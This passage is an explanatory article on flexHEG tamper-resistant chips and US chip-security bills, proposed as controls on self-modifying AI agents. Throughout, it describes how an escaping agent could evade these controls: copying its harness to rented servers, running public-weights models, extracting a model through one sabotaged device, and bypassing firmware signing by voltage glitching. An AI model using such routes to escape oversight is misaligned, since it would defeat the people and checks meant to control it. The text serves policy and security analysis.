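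However, most of Hope's documented changes are to its harness, and a harness normally runs on an ordinary processor outside the enclosure. The weights on the accelerator would be the same before and after such an edit. Harness edits can matter a great deal, since they alone produced the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. To catch them, the receipt would have to identify both the harness and the model. The guarantee processor would also have to accept requests only from a harness whose measurement matches the receipt, so every edit would need a new test.

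Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only approved flexHEG chips can decrypt it. An agent trying to escape could still copy its harness to a rented server, but it would have to use a different model there. Encryption protects only models that have never been outside the system. The agent could download a model whose weights are already public, so the value of encryption depends on how much worse the agent would be with that model.

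### What the chip would reveal

According to the 2024 memo, the chips could enforce rules without a central register, location tracking or inspections. Petrie and colleagues no longer consider this realistic. A chip can't detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system intends to repair them or exploit them, so authorities would sometimes need more information. The first enclosures would also need occasional inspection, and inspectors would have to know where the chips were.

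Aarne and Petrie propose several protections. Users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. The rules would apply to specialised AI chips, not to phones or personal computers. The hardware could also permanently allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, though they expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. This exemption would leave a gap for any agent that needed only a small model.

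Owners might still fear that a later update would make their chips report everything. Dalrymple originally proposed that the rules forbid such updates, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could define the forbidden updates precisely enough. A simpler protection would let owners decline updates, so that in practice the rules could only become looser. But then nobody could impose a new restriction after discovering that an approved agent was dangerous.

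### Whether the enclosure would hold

A flexHEG enclosure should make attacks like DDRop harder, because an attacker would have to get past the tamper sensors to reach the memory inside. But Aarne and Petrie warn that the science of physical defences is less mature than cryptography, and that engineers can't easily prove an enclosure secure the way they can with some software.

They would therefore have several countries watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them. The chance falls to about 10% if there were 100, and to 0.1% if there were only one.

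This is reasonable protection against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because the state would need to sabotage a great many chips. It is much weaker against someone who wants to free an agent. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a model from the system might take only one compromised device, after which the model could run on ordinary hardware indefinitely.

### Chips already in use

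New rules would not affect accelerators that lack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

The wait would probably be longer for self-modifying agents, because an agent only needs to run a finished model, and an old chip that is too slow to train a leading model can still do that.

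Petrie and Aarne reply that existing machines could be modified. A company could replace a server's network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor, then enclose the machine. A firmware update could be even quicker, and could make a chip stop running unless its manufacturer or a regulator renewed its permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also recommends pursuing such licences alongside flexHEG. The chip's manufacturer would have to cooperate, because current accelerators generally accept only firmware that it has signed. An attacker might get around the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at exactly the right moment.

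Aarne and Petrie propose an international register for older chips that nobody can modify. An owner with a hidden stockpile would have good reason not to register it.

### Prototypes and products in late 2026

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs "conceptual" in June 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside an accelerator, but this is far less than a processor that can approve or refuse its work. Ammann and Dalrymple asked for about $30 million over three years to build a mature prototype, so a programme that began when their essay appeared would finish in 2028.

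Some simpler parts already exist. Nvidia's recent accelerators can attest to their configuration, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that prove their identity and firmware with keys held in hardware. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can show customers which country their chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, says working prototypes of location checks run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

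Nvidia has since gone further and will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These tools help find smuggled chips but don't check whether anyone has approved the agent running on them.

### What the American bills would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also concerns smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic visits to the buyer's premises would count as such a mechanism, but Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for a visit announced in advance.

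News reports differ on whether the bill requires location tracking. The committee's text appears to let the department choose the method, and ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it requires neither tracking technology nor a remote off switch.

The chip industry has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that executives also argue compulsory tracking would discourage foreign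 buyers and help Chinese competitors.

By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it and other chip measures on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65%.

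Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify an operating licence before it connects. In 2025 he told Reuters about a similar idea, which was to stop unlicensed chips from starting at all. This approach is closer to flexHEG because the chip itself would not work without a licence. But the licence would cover the chip, not the software, so an operator could still run any version of an agent on a licensed chip.
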